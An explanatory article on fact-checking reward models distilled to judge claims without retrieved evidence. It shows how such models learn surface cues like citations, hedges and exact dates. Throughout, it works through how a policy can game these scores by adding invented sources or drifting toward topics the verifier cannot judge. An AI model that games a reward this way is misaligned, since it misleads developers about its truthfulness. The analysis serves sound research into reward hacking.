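# Distilled fact-checking verifiers that learn surface cues instead of checking evidence

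## How fact-checking verifiers are turned into cheap reward models

A fact-checking verifier is a program that estimates whether the statements in a text are true. More careful verifiers search the web or an encyclopedia and compare each statement with the results. Developers of language models use verifiers to measure how often a model makes things up, and some also use them to train models to do so less. But training requires very many judgements, and searching is slow. One shortcut is to train a second, faster model to predict the verifier's judgements without looking anything up.

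That cheaper model, a distilled verifier, can still be right, because it may have learned the relevant fact in training. But it may also have learned what true statements tended to look like in its training data (an exact date, a source in brackets, a cautious "probably") and give high scores to anything written that way. A language model trained against those scores can then raise them by adopting this style without learning the facts.

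### One answer through a grounded verifier

A grounded verifier retrieves evidence for a statement and judges the statement against it. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline that most such systems share. Suppose someone asks a language model about Magna Carta and it replies, "King John granted Magna Carta on 15 June 1215 (British Library). It stayed in force until his death in October 1216."

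A language model first splits the reply into claims, which are single statements that a reader could independently check as true or false. It replaces words like "it" and "his" with names so that each claim makes sense alone. The reply yields three claims: John granted Magna Carta on 15 June 1215; Magna Carta stayed in force until John's death; John died in October 1216. The pipeline sends each claim to a search engine as a query. A language model then compares the claim with the passages the search returns and gives a verdict, usually "supported" or "not supported". The claim about the grant passes because any encyclopedia has the date, and the claim about John's death also passes. The claim that Magna Carta stayed in force fails because Pope Innocent III annulled the charter in August 1215.

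The last step is to combine the three verdicts into one number. The simplest score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims, here 2/3. Precision alone favours very short answers, so Rajendhran and colleagues combine it with R = min(1, C/K), where C is the number of claims in the answer and K is the median number across answers. The final score is the harmonic mean 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision. If the median answer made six claims, the Magna Carta reply would have R = 0.5 and its score would drop from 0.67 to 0.57. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a harsher yes-or-no reward that depends on whether the response contradicts the retrieved documents anywhere, so the annulment claim alone would make the reply fail.

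The words "(British Library)" add nothing to the score at any step of this calculation. If the search had found no page that dates the grant to 15 June, the claim would have failed with or without the citation.

### Policies, reward models and the price of a search

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy answers a prompt, a reward function scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting too far from a reference model, often the model it started from, so that it doesn't lose normal language as its scores rise. For arithmetic or code, an ordinary program can produce the score by comparing the answer with a known result or running the code. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that long factual answers can't be checked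 this way. In such cases, developers commonly use a reward model, which is a learned model whose scores are used to train the policy.

Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them. In the usual version, the training signal for an answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, so only differences within the group matter. If eight answers to the Magna Carta question contain the same facts and two of them name a library, a reward model that gives higher scores to answers with citations will push the policy towards those two.

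The same method multiplies the number of judgements. *VeriFastScore* describes how VeriScore, an earlier pipeline, checks one typical answer: 14 sentences produce 23 claims, which require 14 calls to an extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to a judging model. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a large training run with 512 prompts per batch, eight answers per prompt and 100,000 batches, or roughly 400 million reward calls. At 100 seconds each, one after another, they would take about 1,300 years. Running them in parallel would take less time, but would still require more than nine billion searches.

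The same problem appears in published factuality runs, which are far smaller than that. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) timed a run with 64 prompts per batch and eight answers per prompt. With FActScore, another grounded pipeline, as the reward, one training step took 1,141 seconds, of which computing the reward took 1,056 and writing the answers took 35. Their own reward, which does no searching during training, took 127 seconds per step after a one-time preparation of about 20 hours.

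Grounded rewards are still possible, so distillation is a decision about money and engineering, and the evidence checking it replaces is getting cheaper. Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds by sending requests in batches to a pool of servers, each running a 70-billion-parameter model, and they trained a policy directly on the resulting verdicts. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that decides when to search. It makes three or four searches per answer, while five earlier systems averaged between 16 and 107.

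### Distillation, step by step

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, which takes more compute to run. Here the teacher is a grounded verifier and the outputs are its verdicts. Li and colleagues describe the three stages in enough detail to follow: collecting answers, labelling them, and training the student on the labels.

One team sampled eight answers to each of about 13,000 questions from the model they meant to improve, and used an extraction model to split the answers into claims. They retrieved ten passages for each claim from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and a 72-billion-parameter model used these to label the claim "support", "refute" or "not enough information". For the middle-sized of their three models, this produced about 552,000 supported claims, 26,000 refuted claims and 115,000 with not enough information. The team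 dropped this last group, copied each refuted claim three times and removed supported claims until they outnumbered the refuted ones two to one. They then fine-tuned a student model to answer "True" or "False" from the claim alone. During reinforcement learning, the student estimates the probability that each claim in a new answer is true, and the average over claims becomes part of the reward.

On test sets of 3,000 claims, half of them true, the students agreed with the labels 82 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Before any training on verdicts, the same models had already reached 78, 81 and 82 percent, from smallest to largest, with only a few worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on many expensive verdicts added between one and four points, so the students had most of their skill beforehand. This fits the idea that they rely on facts learned in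 earlier training, though accuracy alone cannot establish that.

Claims that could not be settled using Wikipedia were discarded, so the student was not trained on them, even though they outnumbered the refuted claims by more than four to one. A policy will still produce such claims, and the student has to score them. The prompt instructs the student to answer "False" when a claim goes beyond its knowledge, and Li and colleagues intend the reward to keep the policy within what the original model knew. But the labels came from Wikipedia, so they don't show which claims go beyond the student's own knowledge.

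### What the student receives as input

Some distilled student models still receive the evidence as input. *VeriFastScore* takes an answer together with the search results, then extracts and judges all the claims in a single pass. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) likewise uses a distilled reward model to check an agent's reasoning against the information it retrieved. These students need fewer model calls but still require a search.

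Other students receive only the text, as in the Baidu recipe. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had a large model with web search label the factual statements in another model's answers. They then trained probes to predict those labels from the activations alone, and used further probes as rewards at roughly a ninetieth of the cost of the searching model.

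Text-only students and probes are both evidence-blind, meaning they score a text without any evidence for or against it. A probe reads a model's activations, so it may well have better access to the information stored in that model. But those activations are computed from the text and the model's fixed weights, so they contain no information about the outside world that wasn't already in one or the other.

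Scoring claims without checking evidence can work rather well. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a claim is true from its wording and a model's stored knowledge, and proposes using such scorers as reward models. Across nine datasets and three small models, the paper's best method, which uses the model's internal activations, averaged 73.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect ranking of false claims above true ones. The same small models averaged 77.5 when given search snippets in the prompt. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 84.0 without searching. The trained methods in this comparison learned from questions with known answers, not from a grounded verifier's verdicts, so they are closely related to distilled verifiers but are not examples of them.

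The surface cues available to the student also depend on how much of the answer it receives. Li and colleagues score claims after an extraction model has rewritten them as self-contained statements. This rewriting may remove a bracketed source or a "probably", but it keeps exact dates, names and familiar phrasing. A student that scores the whole answer has access to all of these cues, as does a probe on a model that has processed the whole answer.

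### Three routes to a correct score

A student might give a high score to the claim that King John granted Magna Carta on 15 June 1215. One explanation is that the student learned the date during training and can use it without retrieval. If so, changing the date to 15 June 1225 should lower the score.

An error can also show up as a contradiction within the text. If the answer had said that John died in 1216 and then that he reissued the charter in 1217, a reader who knew no English history could tell that something was wrong. A student model that receives the whole answer can learn to catch such contradictions, but one that scores isolated claims mostly cannot, because it receives the conflicting statements separately.

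The student may also rely on surface cues, features of a text that can change without changing whether the claim is true. A citation such as "(British Library)" is a surface cue, and so is a hedge. Testing for reliance on precise detail takes more care than deleting a citation, because replacing "on 15 June 1215" with "in 1215" leaves a true statement true but also makes the claim weaker and harder to get wrong.

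For a famous event, the different ways of judging a claim usually give the same score, so a correct score does not show which one the student used. Their scores can differ for events after the student's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A search would settle in seconds who won an election held after that date, but the student has no record of the result. It can only check whether the answer contradicts itself, draw on general regularities, such as the usual timing of elections or the parties that tend to win them, and judge the surface features of the text.

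### The failure and its neighbours

An evidence-blind student changes its score when only a surface cue changes, and keeps the same score when the truth changes but the text looks much the same. Researchers can test for the first failure with matched pairs, which are two texts that differ in only one feature, such as the Magna Carta reply with and without its citation. A student with this fault can still agree with the grounded verifier on most ordinary text, as long as citations and truth are correlated there.

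The grounded verifier's own errors are a separate problem. It often retrieves the wrong page or misreads the right one. On a human-annotated test set, Zheng and colleagues found that five existing search-based verifiers accepted between 36 and 66 percent of the unsupported claims. Six models without search accepted between 41 and 97 percent, so the ranges overlap considerably. Rajendhran and colleagues warn that a student may inherit its teacher's mistakes. Better retrieval or a better judge would reduce those mistakes, but neither would give an evidence-blind student anything to check a claim against.

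Rewriting a sentence will not expose a false memory. A student model that learned a wrong date in training will score that date highly in any wording.

Policies can also exploit a grounded reward without making false claims. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a policy was asked who Leon Wildes was. Its answer called him an immigration attorney, stated that it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The verdicts on those facts were correct, but the reward didn't measure whether the facts answered the question. An audit compares the student's scores on a sample of the policy's current answers with the grounded verifier's verdicts, so it would not flag this answer. It could catch a policy that had learned to attach sources to invented dates, provided the grounded verifier found the right pages.

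## Why a model trained on verdicts without evidence learns correlates

An evidence-blind student has to match the grounded verifier's verdicts without seeing the pages they are based on. A short calculation gives the best possible match from the text alone, and this match uses surface cues even when training works perfectly.

### The score with the lowest loss

Let x be the text, V the verdict (1 for "supported", 0 for "not supported") and s the student's score for x. Let p stand for P(V = 1 | x), the probability of a supported verdict given the text. Under squared loss the penalty is (s − V)², and its average for texts like x is

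p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only s depends on the student. The loss on a text x is therefore lowest when s = p, which makes (s − p)² zero and leaves p(1 − p), the variance of V given x. Averaged over all texts, the lowest possible loss is E[Var(V | x)].

Cross-entropy, the more common loss for classifiers, is −log s when V = 1 and −log(1 − s) when V = 0. Its average is −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s), so the best score is again s = p. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats it as the standard way to train a model to report probabilities.

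The loss doesn't depend on why a text passed or failed. If texts with a citation passed more often than otherwise similar texts without one, a student that ignored citations would have a higher loss than one that used them. The score that minimizes the loss ignores a cue only if the cue doesn't improve predictions of the verdict made from the rest of the text.

These probabilities are those in the training set after any rebalancing. Li and colleagues at Baidu started with about 21 supported claims for each refuted one and trained on a ratio of two to one. A claim with a 0.95 chance of support in the original data has odds of 19 to 1. Rebalancing divides those odds by about 10.6, so the best score for the claim drops to about 0.64. Gans derives the same kind of shift for losses that weight one class more heavily. The shift changes all the scores but not their order, so a cue that raised the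 score before rebalancing still raises it afterwards.

A real student has to give similar scores to many claims that it cannot tell apart, and p is the share of supported verdicts among them. A student that had stored every fact could settle V from x alone, leaving no variance, because a single claim such as "King John granted Magna Carta on 15 June 1215" is simply true. Gans handles this by treating the ground truth as unknown, so that the quality of a text is a probability averaged over the ways the world might be.

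More verdicts of the same kind shrink (s − p)², because the student gets a better estimate of p. The student also estimates more accurately how well a citation predicts the verdict. The extra verdicts don't change p(1 − p), except that the student can learn a fact from each labelled claim, which helps if that fact comes up again.

### What further processing cannot add

By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, anything a program computes from x alone carries at most as much information about V as x does. A student with a larger network or a longer chain of reasoning can make better use of the text and of the facts stored in its weights. But if two possible worlds would produce the same text and no stored fact distinguishes them, no amount of computation will let the student tell them apart.

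Gans proves a closely related result about probabilities. If a process that does not depend on the outcome blurs a signal about it, the probabilities based on the blurred signal are averages of those based on the original, which pulls them towards the base rate. A grounded verifier works from the text and the retrieved pages, and deleting the pages blurs that signal. Without the pages, the student might give 0.75 to every claim in a group where the verifier gives a mixture of ones and zeros.

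### Teachers who see more than their students

Researchers studied this arrangement long before anyone distilled a fact-checker. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist (2009) used the term "privileged information" for inputs that a learner has only during training. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) combined the idea with distillation. In its running example, the student must recognise cancer from an image of a biopsy, while the teacher learns from an oncologist's written report on the same biopsy. The student then trains on both the teacher's predictions and the true labels.

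A teacher is meant to help the student learn faster. In hard problems, a learner's error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and in easy ones it can shrink in proportion to 1/n. At the faster rate, a thousand examples reduce error about as much as a million do at the slower rate. Lopez-Paz and colleagues conclude that a teacher helps most when data are scarce. In their example, the oncologist describes tissue that is visible in the image, so a good enough student could find the same signs. But a web page that reports an election result contains information that the claim does not. In that case, a teacher can help the student learn P(V = 1 | x) sooner, but it can't help the student predict V any better than that probability allows.

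*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the matching result for agents that learn to act by copying a teacher. A student that minimises cross-entropy learns the teacher's average behaviour over all situations the student cannot tell apart. This is the same conditional expectation as before, with actions in place of verdicts.

One of their examples shows how badly a student can do by averaging its teacher's actions. An agent faces four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the agent could learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give a penalty of 2, and the good door changes from round to round. A teacher that knows which door is good opens it at once. A student that copies the teacher without knowing this picks one of the three at random and loses 2/3 per round on average,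 when it could have earned 1 by learning the code. A distilled verifier's equivalent of learning the code would be to ask for a search, but the verdicts contain no examples of that because the teacher had already searched.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for perfect imitation: given what the student observes, nothing else the teacher observes affects what the teacher does. If the teacher acts differently in two situations that look identical to the student, and those situations occur, the loss cannot reach zero. The paper's remedy is to train the teacher to act only on information that the student can also recover. That makes sense for a robot whose teacher had a full map. In fact-checking, it would train the teacher to ignore the pages it retrieved, which removes the reason for having a grounded teacher.

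Giving the teacher better information doesn't reliably improve the student. *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank (2022)* examines systems that rank products for shoppers. Whether a shopper put a product in the basket was the best predictor of a purchase, but a teacher with that information did not produce the best student. The paper explains this using a linear model, in which a more predictive feature lets the teacher account for more of the outcome but also makes the student's estimates noisier. A grounded verifier with better retrieval might therefore give more accurate verdicts without producing a better student.

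Recent work on language models finds a similar problem when the teacher is a copy of the student that also receives the reference answer. *DAPD* (2026) divides the teacher's guidance into what the student could recover from its prompt and what depends on the answer. Training on both parts together encourages the student to make confident predictions without the information that would support them. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports relative losses of up to 17 percent in models that reason at length, although the same information helped instruction-tuned models. The review ranks privileged information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution, so a page that confirms or refutes a claim must rank near the top.

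*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tries to make such training work by training teacher and student together in one set of weights. It keeps the teacher's behaviour close to the student's, so that the student can reproduce successful behaviour without the extra information. This could plausibly work where the student can learn a method for reaching the answer, but no method can derive the result of an unfamiliar election from the wording of a claim about it. These studies train models to produce text or actions rather than verdicts, so their argument about information applies to distilled verifiers better than their effect sizes do.

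### A thousand claims

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 claims, half with a citation and half without. Of the cited claims, 90 percent are true, compared with 60 percent of the uncited ones. Assume the grounded verifier makes no mistakes and the student can use only whether a claim has a citation. The student's best scores are then 0.90 for cited claims and 0.60 for uncited ones. The average score is 0.75, which matches the share of claims that are true (750 of 1,000).

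This student relies on a single mark on the page, yet it is calibrated, meaning that among claims with a given score, the share of true claims equals that score. Its average squared error is 0.165, lower than the 0.1875 of a student that gives every claim 0.75. Given one true claim and one false claim picked at random, it ranks the true one higher 70 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

Calibration therefore can't show that a student checks anything. The student that gives 0.75 to everything is calibrated too, as is any predictor that ignores its input and reports the base rate (*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026)). An experiment in *InfAlign* (2024) added a stock phrase to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse response. Calibrated reward models kept more of their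 accuracy than uncalibrated ones. That calibration procedure may have reduced reliance on the phrase, but matching scores to frequencies doesn't by itself prevent such reliance, since the citation student is perfectly calibrated and depends entirely on the cue.

Suppose the policy now adds a citation to each of the 500 bare claims and changes nothing else. The student scores all 1,000 claims at 0.90, so the average score rises by 0.15 while the truth rate stays at 0.75. The student's weights haven't changed, but its score of 0.90 was the truth rate among the claims the policy originally cited. It doesn't measure how often the newly cited claims are true.

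*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) makes this distinction precise. When people change their behaviour in response to a scoring rule, the paper calls the change improvement if it raises both the score and the quality the score stands for, and gaming if it raises only the score. Suppose a company selects programmers by their contributions to open-source software. Extra contributions are improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. The same records of past applicants could fit either explanation.

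*2-Step Agent* (2026) gives a numerical example with two worlds. In the first, people usually take an action at strength 1, and each unit raises the outcome by 1. In the second, the usual strength is −1, and each unit lowers the outcome by 1. The action contributes +1 on average in both worlds, so the recorded data look the same and lead to the same calibrated predictor, even though more of the action helps in the first world and harms in the second. For the same reason, collecting more verdicts on existing answers will not show a developer what happens when a policy starts adding citations.

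A cue that doesn't cause truth can still lead to improvement if the easiest way to produce the cue is to change the underlying quality it reflects. Miller and colleagues construct an example of this. The same would happen with citations if finding a true, documented claim were easier than making up a source, but a language model can make up a source in a few extra words.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar course in an actual training run, which trained a legal reasoning model on a reward based on surface features. Over about 15,000 reward calls, that reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The developers chose those features deliberately, so the run shows how a policy responds to such a reward but not how strongly a distilled verifier relies on cues.

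### When optimisation also lowers the truth rate

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term "reward hacking" only when a proxy reward correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy had. By that definition, adding 500 empty citations in the citation example isn't reward hacking, because it left the true reward unchanged.

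Gans works through a small case that does meet the definition. A model can give three answers, which are acceptable with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It normally gives the first two 49 percent of the time each and the third 2 percent of the time, so its average quality is 0.743. The reward combines true quality with a spurious feature that is strongest in the worst answer, so the three answers receive 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In normal use, reward and quality rise together because the worst answer is so rare. Under strong optimisation, the model gives that answer almost every time, and quality falls to 0.4. This reward is not calibrated, since it gives 0.64 to an answer that is acceptable 40 percent of the time. An error on 2 percent of outputs barely changes an average, so a distilled verifier could have a similar error and still pass an ordinary accuracy test.

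### Correlations between questions and within them

Training on a calibrated cue can also make a policy's answers true more often. Suppose that, for every question, the policy's existing cited answers are true 90 percent of the time and its other answers 60 percent. If training only makes those cited answers more frequent, the truth rate rises towards 0.90 along with the score. Gans shows why this happens under the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Average quality cannot fall if r equals the true probability that each answer is acceptable, or if r is correct on average among the answers to each question.

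Citations might instead be more common in answers about well-documented subjects. A policy might always cite a source when a question is about Magna Carta and seldom when it is about an obscure medieval abbot. Across all questions, claims with citations are then more likely to be true, but for any one abbot, an answer with a citation is no more likely to be true than one without. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares answers to the same question. The Magna Carta answers all have citations, so it cannot favour some of them for having one. Only some of the abbot answers have citations, and the update favours those. The policy ends up with an average score of 0.90 and a truth rate of 0.75.

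*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su et al., 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. Of the individual answers its verifier scored as 80 to 90 percent likely to be correct, 92 percent were correct. Among answers selected as the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, only 78 percent of those in the same band were correct. Scores calibrated separately for each question would stay accurate after that selection, so the verifier probably scored answers too high on hard questions and offset this by scoring them too low on easy ones. The figures come from the model's own developers, and they don't cover a policy trained against the score, which would have far more than 32 attempts at finding a weakness.

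### How far stored knowledge helps

A defender of text-only scoring could fairly object that the citation student has unrealistically little stored knowledge. When a student has the relevant fact stored, the best score gives the citation no weight. The Baidu students' high accuracy before any training on verdicts supports this objection.

Suppose the student can use stored knowledge to settle half of the claims with citations and half of those without, or 500 of the 1,000 in total. It gives 1 to each true claim it can settle and 0 to each false one.

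| Claims | Number | True | Score at first | Score once all carry citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled and true | 375 | 375 | 1 | 1 |
| Settled and false | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsettled, with a citation from the start | 250 | 225 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unsettled, without a citation at first | 250 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 0.75 (average) | 0.825 (average) |

The gap between score and truth has halved to 0.075. All of it comes from the 250 claims that initially had no citation and that the student cannot settle from stored knowledge. Adding a citation raises the score of each by 0.30. If stored knowledge covered all such claims, adding citations would not raise the policy's score.

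Assuming an even spread favors the student, because claims about famous subjects are more likely both to have citations and to be covered by the student's stored knowledge. If the student can settle 400 of the 500 claims with citations but only 100 of the 500 without, it still settles half of the total. But the 400 unsettled claims without citations can each gain 0.30, which makes the gap 0.12.

The policy can also change what it writes about. In the table, a false claim that the student can settle earns 0, while an unsettled claim with a citation earns 0.90. If the policy replaces the 125 false claims with cited claims on obscure subjects and gets 60 percent of them right, the truth rate rises to 0.825, because the claims it replaced were all false. The average score rises to about 0.94, so the gap between the score and the truth rate widens from 0.075 to about 0.11. Stored knowledge has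 made the policy more truthful here, but it has also moved the policy towards claims that the student can't judge.

The defender is right under the condition that Mammadov and colleagues give for perfect imitation, which is that the retrieved pages would not change the verdict given the text and the student's stored facts. This is a reasonable assumption for well-documented history, basic science and other subjects where the facts are stable and widely repeated, as long as the policy keeps writing about them. It often fails for minor biographies, local events and exact figures. Stored knowledge that is good on average is not enough, because a policy under training can shift toward subjects the student knows little about.

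### Events after the cutoff

Without evidence, a student of any size cannot tell whether a claim about an event after its training cutoff is true. Suppose the claim is that the opposition won an election with 52.3 percent of the vote, and the election took place after the cutoff. A grounded verifier would find the result and judge the claim by it. The student has the same weights and receives the same sentence whether the claim is true or false, so it must give the same score.

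Without the evidence, the student can rely only on base rates, plausibility and surface cues. For example, a result of 52.3 percent is more believable than one of 97 percent. Such judgements may be very useful when events go as expected, but the student gives a low score to an accurate report of a surprising result. A policy that had looked up the result would then lose reward for reporting it.

Stored knowledge can also go out of date. A student may give a high score to the name of a prime minister who has since left office and a low score to the name of the successor.

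Training on recent verdicts can bring the student's knowledge forward a little, but only for the facts that the labelled claims happened to mention.

Cues carry over to later events more easily than facts do. If 90 percent of the labelled claims with citations were true, the student can assign the same probability to a cited claim about next year's election, even if only half of such claims turn out to be true. Training can't correct that estimate because it includes no verdicts on later events.

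## Experiments that take the evidence away

To measure how well a model can predict verdicts without evidence, researchers usually train a claim-only baseline, a classifier that learns from claims and their labels but never receives the evidence. If it beats guessing, the wording of the claims, together with anything the classifier learned in earlier training, carries information about the verdict. Its score is a minimum, since a better classifier might score higher.

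### Labels that the wording gave away

FEVER is a widely used set of claims that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia, each labeled "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, to predict the label from the claim alone. BERT was right 61.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for always guessing the same label. NSMN, a leading system with access to the evidence, scored only eight percentage points higher than BERT.

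Much of the explanation is that workers who had to turn a true sentence into a false one often just negated it. Schuster and colleagues scored each two-word phrase w for each label l by p(w, l) · log(p(l | w)/p(l)). The first factor favours common phrases, and the logarithm is large when a phrase makes the label much more likely than usual. "Did not" had the highest score for "refutes", and "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" were also near the top. In the training data, 83 percent of the occurrences of "did not" and 90 percent of those of "yet to" were in refuted claims.

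A phrase that predicts the label across a dataset may not show whether a particular claim is true. One of the paper's examples is "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A system that retrieves her Wikipedia page should change its answer after the win, but a classifier that sees only the claim can't.

Policies probably don't make most of their mistakes by negating true sentences, so a distilled verifier may never learn this association. It would instead learn whatever wording went with the policy's mistakes, and that wording can't be identified from FEVER.

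### Separating cues from stored knowledge

BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so it may have learned some of the answers there. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of InferSent, an older classifier, on the claims alone. One version started from GloVe embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on how people use it in a large body of text, and so contain some knowledge of the world. The other started from random numbers. The GloVe version scored 57.3 percent and the random version 54.1. Guessing would score about 33 percent, so the GloVe version beat it by 24 points and the random version by about 21.

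This is good evidence that InferSent relied mainly on phrasing. It is weaker evidence about BERT, and weaker still about a current language model, which stores far more knowledge than a table of word embeddings.

The paper introducing FactKG, a later dataset built on a knowledge graph, reports a similar comparison. It trained two models on the claims alone, BERT and a biomedical language model that it describes as never having trained on Wikipedia. BERT was more accurate, but the biomedical model also beat guessing. The gap gives a rough idea of how much knowledge from Wikipedia helps, although the biomedical model may also be worse at everyday English.

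The choice of labels also affects how well a model scores without evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on FEVER claims with and without an evidence sentence. With three labels, it scored 61.5 percent without the evidence and 88.9 percent with it. When the "not enough info" claims were removed, the scores rose to 79.1 and 92.2 percent. Assuming equal numbers of each label, the claims alone provided about half of the full model's advantage over guessing with three labels, and 69 percent with two. The Baidu recipe described earlier also discards undecided claims before training its student. If the same pattern holds there, testing on the remaining claims makes a student without evidence look better than it would on everything a policy writes.

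Results were similar on HoVer, a dataset whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. A model scored 63.7 percent from the claim alone and 81.2 percent with the full evidence. Random guessing between the two labels would score 50 percent, so the model's advantage over guessing with the claim alone was 44 percent of its advantage with the full evidence.

### Models that had the evidence and relied on the claim

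Schuster and colleagues also built a 956-item test in which the claim alone does not reveal the label. They started with a claim such as "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a Wikipedia sentence that confirms it. They then wrote a contrary claim, that Roth is an American actor, and altered the sentence to support it. Pairing each claim with each sentence gives four items, two supported and two refuted. Every claim appears once with each label, so a classifier that ignores the evidence and chooses between these labels must score exactly 50 percent.

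Three models that received both claim and evidence scored between 81 and 86 percent on ordinary FEVER claims with these two labels, but between 56 and 59 percent on the newly created pairs. That is little better than chance, even though the models were given the sentence that settled each claim. A distilled verifier that receives search results could fail in the same way if the wording of the claims predicted its teacher's verdicts well enough during training.

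Schuster and colleagues attribute the drop to telltale phrases in the training data, but many of the new items also contradict the real world. In one, the evidence was altered to say that Aristotle never visited Athens, and a model could get it wrong by relying on stored facts about his life. The test therefore shows that the models made little use of the evidence, but not whether they relied on phrasing or on stored facts instead.

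Changes to training helped somewhat. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight to claims in which a telltale phrase occurred with an unexpected label, which raised BERT's score on the new pairs from 58.3 to 61.6 percent. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) compared later methods, the best of which scored 66.3 percent on the symmetric test.

### Claims that people made in public

FEVER's false claims were written by workers for the dataset, and real-world false claims may be harder to recognise. AVeriTeC contains real-world claims with evidence from the web and four possible labels. The AVeriTeC paper reports a macro F1 of 0.17 for a baseline without evidence. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

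That score is about what a program would get by always giving the same answer. In an AVeriTeC sample used in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), 66 percent of the claims were labeled "refuted". A program that always answers "refuted" would have an F1 of 0.80 for that label and zero for the other three, or a macro F1 of 0.20. Its accuracy would be 66 percent, slightly higher than the 65.0 percent of the study's grounded verifier. When one label dominates, accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a verifier checks evidence.

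A low claim-only score doesn't prove that real-world claims are free of cues, because a stronger model might find some. A small gap between the scores with and without evidence also doesn't prove that cues are strong, because the evidence itself may be uninformative. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* found that RoBERTa did better on two other datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, when it saw the claim alone than when it also saw the accompanying sentence. That sentence isn't real evidence in those datasets, so it gave the model little useful information.

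The score with evidence is also an imperfect ceiling, because a system can fail even when it has all the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues gave a nine-billion-parameter model small collections of passages in which the right evidence was easy to find. Their simplest search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and the model had all the evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model abstained on 15 and gave a definite verdict on 18, which the system's validation rules overturned.

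One of those claims was that Labor Day is "incapable" of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this and correctly explained why, but then entered "supported" as its verdict, which the validation rules changed to "not enough information". "Incapable" is also among FEVER's telltale words, so a claim-only classifier could well have given the right answer without seeing any evidence, which makes agreement with the correct label a poor guide to which system checked the evidence.

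### The same judge with and without the source

Current language models contain far more knowledge than BERT did, so the evidence might matter less. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* by giving the same judge the same text with and without its source.

One experiment used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people had labelled whether a document supports each claim. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flag and the share of supported claims they don't. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the document, the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 0.012 higher than the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

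In an example from another dataset, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not give a cost. Without the passages, this answer looks like a careful refusal to guess. A judge that received only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it found a price range per square foot in one of them.

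Two controls help explain the gap. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a document of similar length that belonged to a different item. Without any document, the judge had found 61 percent of the real errors and raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. With the wrong document, it found 76 percent and raised 20.9 false alarms, and with the right one, it found 92 percent and raised 7.5. They also had a judge without the source look for contradictions within the answer. This reduced false alarms, but the share of errors it found fell from 65 to 30 percent because most of the answers were internally consistent but wrong about the source.

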